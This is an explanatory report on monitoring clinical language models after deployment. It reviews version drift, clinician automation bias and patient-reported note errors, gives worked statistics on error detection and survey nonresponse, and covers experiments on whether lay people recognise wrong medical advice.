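# Monitoring clinical language models after deployment: patient surveys, clinician spot checks and outcome tracking

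## Why a clinical language model has to be watched after launch

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. Health systems use language models to write up visits, draft replies to patients, summarize long charts and advise clinicians on diagnosis and treatment. In routine use, the model runs with standing instructions (the prompt), a feed from the patient record and a screen that displays the output. Here, "deployed model" means the model together with these parts, because a fault in any of them can affect the patient.

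Monitoring after deployment means checking whether the deployed system is still accurate and safe once care depends on it. The evidence can come from three sources. Patient signals include surveys, follow-up calls, corrections to notes and complaints. In spot checks, clinicians either review a sample of outputs for real patients (an audit) or run a prepared case with an agreed acceptable answer (a test case). In outcome verification, the health system compares what the model predicted or advised with what later happened to the patient.

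Research on this subject is at an early stage. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 for evidence on clinical AI of any kind after its development and found eighteen studies or reports. Direct evidence from live use was limited and skewed towards radiology.

### What the models do and who sees the output

In 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI, more than double the share a year earlier. This figure and the percentages below come from *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), which weighted survey data from 2,203 hospitals to give national estimates.

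| Use | US hospitals, 2025 | Who sees the output first | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes written from a recording (an "ambient scribe") | 73% | The clinician who was in the room | The patient, later clinicians |
| Decision support (language models or older predictive tools) | 54% | The clinician | Often nobody |
| Messages to patients | 42% | The clinician who answers | The patient, once it is sent |
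| Discharge summaries for patients | 34% | The discharging clinician | The patient, the next doctor |
| Chart summaries for nursing handoff | 33% | The nurse taking over | Often nobody |
| Patient-facing chatbot | 32% | The patient | A clinician who opens the record of the chat |

These figures count hospitals, not clinicians, and a hospital can answer yes even if many of its doctors still type their notes. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* reports that scribe adoption at Stanford Health Care had reached 48%, compared with the 30% executives had expected.

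Whether anyone can notice an error in a model's output depends on who sees it. A doctor reading an AI scribe's draft has just heard the conversation and can check the draft against it. A nurse reading a handoff summary would find it much harder to notice a missing allergy, because nothing on the page shows the omission and the summary is meant to save the nurse from reading the chart. Patients rarely see these summaries. They can usually see the signed visit note, since 99% of US hospitals let patients view their health information online in 2024 (Becker's Hospital Review, *Hospitals made EHR engagement gains but key gaps remain*), but the note doesn't necessarily show which sentences a machine wrote.

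Patient chatbots differ in whether they answer medical questions themselves. TechTarget's *As AI chatbot trend grows, health systems choose to shape it* describes PatientGPT, which Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut launched in March 2026, as answering medical questions on its own. Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026), which built the tool together, say clinicians can review summaries of the chats, but the patient already has the answer by then. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's tool gives no medical advice and only helps patients write a better message to their care team, so a person still supplies the answer.

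### Why a good test goes out of date

Most hospitals do not build these models. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals using generative AI, 85% had tools from third-party developers and 61% had tools from the company that supplies their electronic record. The model can therefore change without the hospital doing anything. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In "version drift", the provider keeps the same model under the same name but changes how it is delivered, for instance its safety filters or default settings. In "product drift", the provider replaces or retires the model, and the old name points to a different one or stops working.

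Outsiders have trouble telling when either has happened. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine companies that sell access to models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offered dated or otherwise versioned model names. Only two published a central list showing which dated version each general name currently points to, and none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale is the one described in the safety documents. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed in service from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions. Insisting on a dated version helps, but the provider can still change the filters, hidden instructions or routing around it. One rater did the scoring, using public documents and standard access, so a large hospital with a good contract may know more than these results suggest.

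A language model's performance on the same task can change over time. *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews* reports how well GPT-4 did one task at three dates. The task was to read follow-up calls from a Chinese heart-imaging trial and decide, for example, whether the patient had died or had surgery. In September 2023, GPT-4 correctly ruled out 90.8% of events that had not happened. That share fell to 80.8% in January 2024 and rose to 97.5% in April 2025, while the share of real events it detected fell from 96.1% to 94.7% to 91.7%. This was a research task, not live care, but a hospital using the model to screen follow-up calls would have had about twice as many false alarms in January 2024 as in September 2023.

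Updates can also help. GPT-4's score on multiple-choice questions for the UK medical licence rose from 88.0% to 93.7% between June 2023 and December 2024, according to *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Gemini changed its answers to seven of twelve scenarios within a year, Copilot to five and ChatGPT to four. Some changes moved towards the guidelines and some away from them. Part of this variation is probably noise, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently on the same day.

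Hospitals also make changes that can affect a model. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, distinguishes vendor updates from local changes such as new analysers, reference ranges and report formats, because the two may need different re-testing. Prompts can change too. At a New York health system, prompt refinements raised the use of AI message drafts from 12% to 20% (*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 2025). Although use rose, any accuracy test on drafts from the old prompt became weak evidence about the new drafts.

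The models also alter the records they later read. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) reports an experiment that placed synthetic AI text in hospital records that predate language models. Tentative diagnoses with no support in the record passed into later AI summaries, and standard metrics did not detect them. How often this happens in real charts is still unknown.

Staff also begin to use a model for cases it was not tested on. A hospital may test a summariser on short clinic visits and find a year later that staff are using it for three-week admissions. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, point out in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* that real questions often differ dramatically from those in test sets and that users keep adapting their prompts as they gain experience.

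The remaining cause is automation bias, clinicians' tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hospitals count on clinicians to correct the draft, and correction works when it happens. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review of speech-recognition notes. But in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next forty were wrong, and on those, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

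In a simulation described in PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when a citation seemed to support it, compared with 92% when there was no citation.

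None of these experiments tracked the same clinicians over months of use, so none directly measured whether clinicians check less carefully as time passes. It is reasonable to guess that they do, and the ten correct mammograms at the start reproduce that process over a much shorter period.

### Steady decay is the wrong expectation

Hospitals monitored AI before language models arrived, and the older practice is based on the assumption that a model becomes less accurate as the patient population changes. For example, developers train a model only to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, using records from a defined population. The model fits those patients a little too closely (this is "overfitting"), so its accuracy falls when the population changes. The hospital can expect this decline and watch for it by comparing today's patients with those in the training data.

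Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this reasoning does not carry over to general language models. Nobody trained such a model to write discharge summaries for one hospital's patients. Most clinical tasks probably lie outside its training data from the first day, and the hospital often does not know what that data contained. So the model never had a close fit to local patients that it could lose as the patient population changed.

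Kellogg and colleagues expect a clinical language model to behave differently across patient populations, in ways a hospital can't reliably predict. They also expect performance to vary with the wording of prompts, changes in medical knowledge, cultural shifts, and the setting in which the model runs. In one hypothetical example, summaries lose information once the input passes a certain length, so performance could fall because there is more text about the patients, even if the patients themselves haven't changed. They would organise monitoring around capabilities such as summarising or translating, and pool signals across the tasks that share one. They also warn that staff may build private uses and never report them, which would leave those uses unmonitored.

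The paper argues this but offers no measurements of drift to support it. The GPT-4 results on follow-up calls fit the argument fairly well on one measure, which dropped ten points and then climbed nearly seventeen instead of declining steadily, but the other measure fell at each date. Part of the older account also still applies. A model that stays frozen while treatment guidelines change will fall further behind them every year, and Kellogg and colleagues themselves list up-to-date knowledge among the things to monitor. A language model that a hospital trains further on its own notes for a single job also partly resembles the sepsis case.

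If they are right, the timing of checks has to change. An annual comparison of patient populations would miss a vendor update in the second month. A hospital would need to re-test the model after every known change and keep monitoring for unannounced ones.

### One wrong dose, from draft to harm

An invented case shows where each kind of evidence is useful. A woman with type 2 diabetes and weak kidneys takes metformin, a common diabetes drug. Her doctor tells her to stay on 500 mg twice a day.

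1. The scribe's draft reads 1,000 mg twice a day. Slips with drugs do occur: *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch word for plant care. That one is easy to spot, and a doubled dose is not. A test case might have exposed the weakness earlier, if someone had run a scripted visit with spoken doses on the live scribe.
2. The doctor signs the note. An audit could now catch the error, provided that this note falls in the sample and the reviewer has the recording. A reviewer with the note alone sees an ordinary dose.
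3. The dose travels from the note to a prescription, say because the doctor renews the drug from the note's medication list. The pharmacy dispenses it, since many people with healthy kidneys take 2,000 mg a day.
4. The patient opens the box and finds stronger tablets. If she remembers that nothing was supposed to change, or reads the note online, she may call. That call is a patient signal, and it may come in time.
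5. Metformin leaves the body through the kidneys, so in her it builds up, and she lands in hospital. Outcome verification could connect the admission to the note. A scribe predicts nothing, though, so someone has to trace the illness back through the prescription, and vomiting in a patient with diabetes has many possible causes.

In the 1960s, Avedis Donabedian, a physician who studied the quality of care, distinguished between process, which is what people do in giving and receiving care, and outcome, which is what happens to the patient's health. By this distinction, test cases and audits measure process, at steps 1 and 2, while outcome verification starts from step 5. Patient signals can concern either, since "the dose in my note is wrong" is about process and "I have been sick since Tuesday" is about outcome. Process errors show up early and often, but many of them hurt nobody. Outcomes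 matter more, but they show up late and are also affected by things other than the model. A health system that measures only one of the two can judge its model to be better or worse than it is.

### Reading the numbers

Suppose a hospital uses a second language model, an "LLM judge", to flag serious medication errors in 1,000 scribe notes. To check the flags, the hospital needs a reference standard, the best available answer to compare an output with. Here the standard comes from two pharmacists who listen to every recording and find 20 notes with a serious error.

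| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the note | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Judge passes the note | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of notes that contain an error, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity is the share of notes with errors that the judge flags, 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of sound notes that the judge passes, 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, only 16 of 65, or about 25%.

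That last figure depends heavily on the base rate. If 100 of the 1,000 notes had errors, the same judge would raise 80 correct flags and 45 false ones, for a positive predictive value of 64%. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Monitoring* describes a model for predicting heart failure readmissions that passed the usual test of ranking patients by risk but was wrong most of the time when it flagged a patient as high-risk. Staff learn to ignore alerts that are usually wrong.

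A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For 16 errors caught out of 20, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 58% to 92%. For 160 out of 200, it narrows to roughly 74% to 85%. These intervals also help show whether a change over time is real. In the follow-up calls, the interval for GPT-4's specificity was 88.9% to 92.6% in September 2023 and 78.1% to 83.4% in January 2024, so chance is a poor explanation for the drop. If the hospital repeated its check next quarter and the judge caught 14 errors out of 20, the hospital couldn't tell from those numbers whether the judge had got worse.

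## Surveys and reports from patients: what they pick up

Patients know things that a reviewer can't learn from a note, such as whether they had the operation listed in their history, what they told the doctor, and how they felt four days later. Health systems gather this knowledge in five main ways, and some are much better than others at finding a model's mistakes.

| Instrument | Example wording | What the answer measures | When a model's error would show |
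|---|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction survey | "Likelihood of recommending the care provider" | The patient's impression of the visit | If the patient noticed the error and thought less of the doctor for it |
| Targeted error question | "Is anything in this note wrong or missing?" | Mistakes the patient can recognise | If the patient has read the note |
| Follow-up call | "Are you better, the same or worse? Have you seen another doctor since?" | Symptoms and further care | If the error made the patient ill, with the cause still to find |
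| Correction to a note | "I take 500 mg, not 1,000 mg" | One specific error | If the patient reads the note and takes the trouble to write |
| Complaint | "You treated me for a disease I don't have" | Harm or distress | Late and rarely, but often in detail |

The first wording comes from Press Ganey, a company whose surveys many US hospitals send after visits. The other wordings are illustrations. CAHPS, a family of standard US questionnaires, also belongs in the first row because its communication questions cover topics such as whether the doctor listened carefully. Penda Health, a clinic chain in Kenya, has used follow-up calls and a satisfaction survey to study its model.

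### Satisfaction can rise while notes are wrong

Hospitals already collect satisfaction scores, so researchers studying AI scribes have tended to use them. *Ambient AI Documentation and Patient Satisfaction in Outpatient Care* (Davis, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared Press Ganey scores for 49 clinicians at the University of Rochester before and after they began using a scribe. On a scale where "good" counts as 75 and "very good" as 100, the average score for clinicians' concern about patients' questions or worries rose from 94.3 to 96.2. The overall assessment rose from 93.7 to 95.0 and the likelihood of recommending the clinician from 94.0 to 94.9, but chance could explain both of these increases.

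It is doubtful that the scribe caused even the first rise. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers couldn't tell which of the surveyed visits had used the scribe. Clinicians who used it for up to half of their visits gained 3.2 points on concern, while heavier users gained 1.8. If the scribe had caused the gains, heavier users would normally have gained more, although the lighter users also started lower and had more room to improve. The survey also drew about 1,640 answers over at least fourteen months before the scribe was introduced, but about 3,030 over at most ten months afterward, so who received the survey, or who answered it, had probably changed.

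For monitoring, the bigger problem is that none of the three items concerned the accuracy of the note. Suppose 1,000 patients answer such a survey and 20 of them have a serious error in their notes. Five of the 20 read their notes, spot the error and mark the doctor down by 50 points each. The average falls by a quarter of a point, which is less than the one to two points it moved at Rochester for reasons nobody could identify. The other fifteen don't know about the error, so they don't lower the score. A scribe that lets the doctor look up from the keyboard may well raise the score, even if it gets doses wrong.

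A stronger study, *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026), found a similar rise in emergency care. It linked individual surveys to individual notes across the 14 emergency departments of Inova Health System in Virginia. When the clinician used a scribe, 82.0% of patients gave the top rating for "Doctors took the time to listen", compared with 76.6% otherwise. The gap remained when the researchers compared visits to the same clinicians. Willingness to recommend the clinician barely differed (77.6% with a scribe and 75.0% without). Clinicians chose which visits to record, so they may have favoured the ones where conversation was easy. More importantly, the researchers did not check the notes for factual errors, omissions or invented content, so we cannot tell from the higher listening score whether the notes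 were better or worse.

*Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026) describes a pilot in which patient satisfaction didn't change, although clinicians who reviewed a random selection of their own notes found occasional invented details and omissions.

In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford Health Care patients after visits where the clinician used an AI scribe. About 70% found the scribe helpful and 74% would want the clinician to use it again, while 19% would not. The researchers did not ask whether patients thought their notes were accurate, or why some of them disliked the tool. Yet accuracy was the most common concern when UC Davis Health surveyed nearly 1,900 patients as it prepared to introduce scribes. In that survey, 39% raised the accuracy of notes and 13% raised privacy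 and security, according to TechTarget's *What patients want to know about AI ambient scribing*.

In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six published evaluations of scribes in real use, including the Rochester study, and found that none measured communication between patients and clinicians with a validated instrument. Ekstrom proposes adding CAHPS or a similar questionnaire to scribe rollouts. That would give better evidence about communication, but a hospital that wants to know about wrong doses would still have to ask about them.

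### Asking patients whether the note is wrong

The best baseline for patient-reported errors in visit notes comes from a 2017 survey, before language models wrote the notes. Bell, Delbanco and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care*, invited 136,815 patients at three US health systems that let patients read their notes online. Of these, 29,656 (21.7%) replied. The analysis covers the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions about mistakes.

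The main question was "Have you ever found anything in your visit notes you thought was a mistake", excluding spelling and typing errors. 4,830 readers (21%) answered yes and another 13% weren't sure. Of those who had found a mistake, 42% called it serious, including 480 people who called it very serious. At two of the three health systems, Bell and colleagues asked these patients to describe the mistake, and 356 descriptions were clear enough to classify.

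| Kind of mistake | Share of the 356 | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 27.5% | Lung cancer, for a patient who had once had a collapsed lung |
| Medical history | 23.9% | No hand pain, for a pianist who came because of hand pain |
| Medication or allergy | 14.0% | An infusion dose wrong by a factor of ten |
| Test, procedure or result | 8.4% | Two cancerous lymph nodes instead of three |
| Physical examination | 6.7% | An examination that, by the patient's account, nobody did |
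| Conversation | 6.7% | A discussion of risks that, by the patient's account, never took place |
| Wrong patient | 6.5% | Records mixed up with those of someone of the same name |
| Wrong side | 3.4% | The wrong eye, for planned surgery |

Some patients described more than one mistake, and the table leaves out several categories, including social history (6.7%), the care plan (4.2%) and a mixed "other" group (14.9%), mostly things missing from the note. Many of these errors could have done real damage. The patient with the third lymph node told the doctor about it, who had read only a summary of the pathology report, and the treatment plan changed.

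So if a hospital installs a scribe and one in five surveyed patients reports having found a mistake, that does not show that the scribe is worse than the hospital's doctors were. But the 21% should be used carefully as a baseline, because it is the share of patients who had found a mistake in any note they had ever read, not the share of notes with mistakes. The figure was 9.9% among people who had read one note in the past year and 27.0% among those who had read four or more. If the scribe is about as good as the old method, the share of patients reporting a mistake in a single AI-drafted note should therefore be closer to 10% than 21%, though this is only a rough guide.

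Nobody checked the 2017 reports against the records. Some were probably disagreements, where the doctor accurately wrote down a judgement that the patient rejected. Others could not have been settled by reading the chart, because a reviewer can't tell from a chart that a conversation recorded in it never happened. The scribe makes an recording of the visit, which the older notes lacked, so a reviewer could listen to it and decide who was right. But UC Davis Health keeps the recording for no more than ten days, so it would be gone by the time a patient read the note before a follow-up appointment three months later.

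The mix of errors may also change even if the total stays the same. In 2017, patients complained about old text that doctors had copied into new notes. Kashiouris and colleagues found copied text in 9.4% of notes written with a scribe and 18.3% of the others, so copied text might become rarer while misheard drug names become more common. None of the scribe studies above included Bell and colleagues' question for patients, so they can't show whether AI-drafted notes contain more or fewer mistakes that patients recognise.

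### Patients reading what a model wrote

In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han and colleagues (2026) had parents and doctors rate the same AI-written summaries. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, notes on 50 children in a heart intensive care unit at Stanford and had it summarise what had changed from one day to the next. Two parents of heart patients and two paediatric cardiologists rated each summary from 1 to 4, with the original notes beside it.

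| Question | Parents | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| How helpful is the summary to a family? | 3.25 to 3.36 (three questions) | 2.97 |
| How readable is it? | 3.36 | Not asked |
| How accurate is it? | Not asked | 3.19 |
| How complete is it? | Not asked | 3.04 |
| How little revision does it need? | Not asked | 2.96 |

The parents rated helpfulness higher than the physicians did, by more than chance would easily explain. The gap is modest, and the physicians may simply underrate how much a worried family values any clear explanation, which is roughly how Han and colleagues interpret it. The blanks in the table matter more for monitoring. Nobody asked the parents about accuracy, so the study can't show whether they saw anything wrong in summaries that they liked but that the physicians, on average, would have revised somewhat. The parents were also reading about other people's children, so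 they lacked the knowledge that a mother who sat by the bed all day could use to spot errors in a summary of that day. Separate experiments have tested whether lay readers can recognise wrong medical advice, where they have no such knowledge to draw on.

The best-documented case of a patient uncovering a deployed model's error comes from London. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. He assumed the letter was an administrative error. The next day, a nurse doing a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his record together. He then requested the full file, which contained a summary by Annie, an Anima Health AI tool that his GP practice used to process incoming documents. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis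 around that time. The summary instead gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City" and recorded a visit for chest pain and probable angina, a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, and a list of drugs with doses.

Matthew Noble, a doctor speaking for the NHS, told Fortune that an employee who reviews such summaries had spotted the mistake but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. A study of whether reviewers notice errors would have counted this as a success, yet the false diagnosis went into the record and presumably led to the screening invitation. The error came to light because the nurse had doubts and the patient persisted. An NHS worker told Fortune that many elderly or less literate patients might never have known.

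Other cases are less well documented but look similar. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, about an AI scribe that changed "null demyelination" to "demyelination", a form of nerve damage seen in multiple sclerosis. According to press text quoted in *Ambient AI in primary care*, a patient forum thread, the patient was an NHS health professional, and the hospital corrected her record only after she queried it. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) gives a second-hand account of a woman who requested her records from a specialist visit and found a history of breast cancer, which she had never had.

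All three patients found a disease in their records that they did not have. This is about the easiest kind of error for patients to recognise, because it is written in the record and concerns a fact they know. Omissions are harder to see, and *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* notes that they are the most common error in other studies of scribes. Patients do catch some of them. One of Bell and colleagues' respondents had discussed dangerously low blood pressure on a heart drug, but the note did not mention it. However, patients can only notice the absence of things they remember saying, and few would notice that the model had left out a kidney result the doctor read from a screen. At least two of the three patients also found the error partly by chance, after a letter or a specialist appointment led them to look at their record.

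### What happens to a correction

A patient who finds an error still has to get someone to act on it. Some of the 2017 respondents described a quick fix and a grateful doctor. Others had tried repeatedly and failed, or waited months. One had told a nurse she felt faint, read in the note that she denied any lightheadedness, reported the discrepancy to the cardiology department and never heard back. Patients whose corrections are ignored are less likely to send another, so the hospital will probably receive fewer of them, and the decline could be mistaken for improvement in the model.

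Even when a patient gets a note corrected, the people who monitor the model may not learn of the error. UC Davis Health lets patients review their notes and suggest edits to the clinician, and KFF Health News' *Can I Opt Out of Having My Doctor Take Notes With AI?* advises patients to contact their provider about mistakes. In both cases the message goes to the clinic, where a doctor can correct the note without reporting the error to anyone else. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that Abridge, which supplied the scribe at Inova, told KFF Health News it monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written feedback. That list doesn't include a channel for patients. Clinicians' edits to the draft also can't reveal an error that the clinician overlooked and the patient found after the clinician signed the note.

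The hospital also cannot expect patients to say that a scribe was involved, because some will report a wrong note without knowing that software drafted it. A patient group quoted in AusDoc's *Is a patient backlash brewing against GPs who use AI scribes?* complains that some Australian practices rely on waiting-room signs alone to obtain consent. The hospital therefore has to use its own logs to store each report with the note it concerns, whether a model drafted that note and, if so, which version. Inova links surveys to notes, which suggests that this is practical.

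### The patients who don't answer

Suppose a hospital emails 1,000 patients with AI-drafted notes and asks whether anything in the note is wrong. Four hundred reply, and 16 of them (4%) report a problem. How many of the 1,000 have a problem they would report if they answered? If none of the 600 silent patients has one, the answer is 16, or 1.6%. If all of them do, it is 616, or 61.6%. Write r for the response rate, q for the share of repliers who report a problem, and s for the unknown share among the silent. Then

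true share = r × q + (1 − r) × s

Since s can be anything from 0 to 1, the range is 1 − r wide, which is 60 percentage points here. Emailing 100,000 patients would give a much narrower confidence interval around the 4%, but if the response rate were still 40%, the range would still be 60 points wide. In the 2017 survey, at least 3.5% of invited patients had found a mistake (4,830 of 136,815), and the upper limit, calculated the same way, is above 80%.

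A rate of 61.6% is implausible, but a manager who gives 4% as the hospital's rate is also guessing, because that figure assumes that patients who didn't respond are just like those who did. It's better to state the guess openly and calculate the result. If patients who didn't respond are between half and three times as likely to have a problem to report as those who did, the true share lies between 2.8% and 8.8%.

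A change in the response rate can distort comparisons between quarters. Suppose the response rate falls from 40% to 30% and the share of respondents reporting a problem rises from 4% to 5%. The number of reports per 1,000 invitations has fallen from 16 to 15, so the higher share could be due entirely to satisfied patients no longer replying rather than to the model getting worse.

The published surveys give some idea of who is absent. Bell and colleagues invited only people who had logged on to the patient portal in the past year, which excluded everyone without access. Of the note readers who answered, 80% were white, 68% had at least a four-year degree, and only 75 out of 22,889 spoke mainly Spanish at home. Shah and colleagues surveyed only English speakers, and 60% of their respondents were 70 or older while 1.5% were under 30. They don't know how many people received their survey, so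 nobody can calculate the crude range for it.

Groups that do answer also differ in how often they report mistakes. After adjusting for other characteristics, Bell and colleagues found that readers with a high school education or less were 0.57 times as likely to report a serious mistake as those with a four-year degree. People who mainly spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 0.60 times as likely to report one as English speakers. I know of no reason to expect either group to have better notes. In the same survey, 31% of readers who worked in health care had found a mistake, compared with 19% of everyone else. Their doctors are unlikely to write worse notes for them, so they are probably better at reading notes. A low count from a less educated group may therefore mean that errors went undetected.

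Patients in fair or poor health who read their notes were 1.89 times as likely as healthier readers to report a serious mistake, perhaps because a long medical history leaves more room for error in a note. But the sickest patients may be too ill to fill in a survey, and those who have died can't. A survey may therefore collect many reports from people with chronic disease but none from the patients whom an error hurt most.

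Several remedies are available, though the scribe studies above tested none of them. Reminders, and phone calls after an unanswered email, generally raise response rates in survey research. Ekstrom proposes sampling a larger share of visits that involve interpreters or several languages. This would make the estimates for those groups more precise. The 2017 survey had so few Spanish speakers that the plausible range for their chance of reporting a serious mistake ran from 0.37 to 2.6 times that of English speakers, which is too wide to be useful. But sampling more visits would not reach the people in those groups who never reply. Weighting the answers by age, language and education has the same limit, because it assumes that patients who don't reply resemble those of the same age, language and education who do.

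Portal logs can narrow the range for how many patients noticed an error. Patients who never opened a note can't have found a mistake in it, so if half of the 600 silent patients never opened theirs, at most 316 of the 1,000 noticed something wrong. The logs don't limit how many notes contain errors, since the unopened ones may still have many.

The hospital would learn more from calling a random 100 of the 600 patients who didn't reply than from sending another thousand emails. Suppose it reaches 80 of them by phone and 8 report a problem. If none of the 20 it couldn't reach has a problem, the share among those who didn't reply is about 8%, and if all of them do, it is about 28%. The range for all 1,000 patients shrinks from 1.6–61.6% to 6.4–18.4%, with some further uncertainty because 100 people is a small sample. Even the lower limit here is above the 4% that the email survey suggested.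 Reaching 80 out of 100 people who ignored an email is optimistic, though, and the callers would need to speak the patients' languages.

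## Experiments on whether patients can recognise a wrong answer

Patients can report only the errors they notice, even if they answer every survey. In routine care, nobody knows at the time which answers are wrong, so researchers have tested lay people on medical advice already graded for accuracy.

### Spotting bad advice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 adults, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, fifteen short chatbot exchanges written by an AI service called Genspark. Ten exchanges gave accurate advice and five gave inaccurate advice. After each one, participants rated how far they agreed that the advice was accurate. They rated the inaccurate advice as inaccurate 58% of the time and as accurate 23% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. They also rated accurate advice as inaccurate 14% of the time.

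| Wrong advice about | Tone of the answer | Called it inaccurate | Called it accurate | Willingness to follow it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heartburn | Confident | 76.5% | 11.3% | 2.44 |
| A child's high fever | Confident | 71.3% | 17.4% | 2.54 |
| A rash | Confident | 58.3% | 21.7% | 2.87 |
| Chest pain | Tentative | 41.7% | 27.0% | 3.75 |
| Headache with disturbed vision | Tentative | 41.7% | 35.7% | 3.71 |

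Denecke and Gabarron suggest that errors are easier to catch when people know a condition is dangerous, as with chest pain, and harder when it is ambiguous, as with rashes or heartburn. Their figures don't support this very well. The fever result fits, but participants rejected the wrong heartburn advice far more often than the wrong chest pain advice.

The content of the wrong answers may matter more. The heartburn answer told the user to ignore the symptom because heartburn is never dangerous, which many people could reject without any medical knowledge. The headache answer blamed eye strain or dehydration and suggested rest and water, which sounds sensible. Participants rejected the two tentative answers least often, but five wrong answers are too few to separate the effect of tone from that of the condition or the advice itself. Other weaknesses are that Denecke and Gabarron decided what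 counted as accurate without a clinician's review and that everyone saw the exchanges in the same order.

At these rates, a hospital would get many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 patients each judge one chatbot answer and 20 of the answers are wrong. The patients would flag about 12 of the wrong answers and about 133 of the 980 correct ones, so only 8% of the flags would be right.

Less blatant errors seem to be much harder to spot. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, an online platform where doctors answer medical questions (*People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, 2024; published in NEJM AI in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*). GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answered the same questions, and four physicians graded its answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people each read ten answers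 without knowing who had written them. The answers came from a pool of 30 by doctors, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones.

| Lay people's judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

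Participants rejected as invalid 19% of the doctors' answers, 13% of the low-accuracy AI answers and 5% of the high-accuracy AI answers. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. A hospital that used these rejection rates to decide which answers to review would have started with the doctors' answers.

The comparison with doctors has several weaknesses. The doctors' forum answers were often clumsily written, and participants found them harder to understand than either kind of AI answer. "Low-accuracy" answers weren't always wrong, because an answer was put in that group if three of the four physicians marked its accuracy as "maybe". The physicians also knew they were grading AI. Shekar and colleagues had other physicians grade answers from AI and doctors. Those who didn't know the source scored the two about the same, while those who did marked the AI answers down. Some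 of the "low-accuracy" answers may therefore have been better than their grades.

GPT-3 is also long out of date. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, to 30 medical questions from Reddit. The physicians rated ChatGPT best on accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people rated all three models favourably, with little difference between them. The sample was tiny, and the lay people rated trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness instead of accuracy. The physicians also flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings, so there were probably few gross errors to find.

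Patients who use a chatbot have to converse with it as well as read its answers, and conversations are harder to study. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios and asked them to name the likely conditions and decide where to seek care. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants filtered out very few of the wrong ones.

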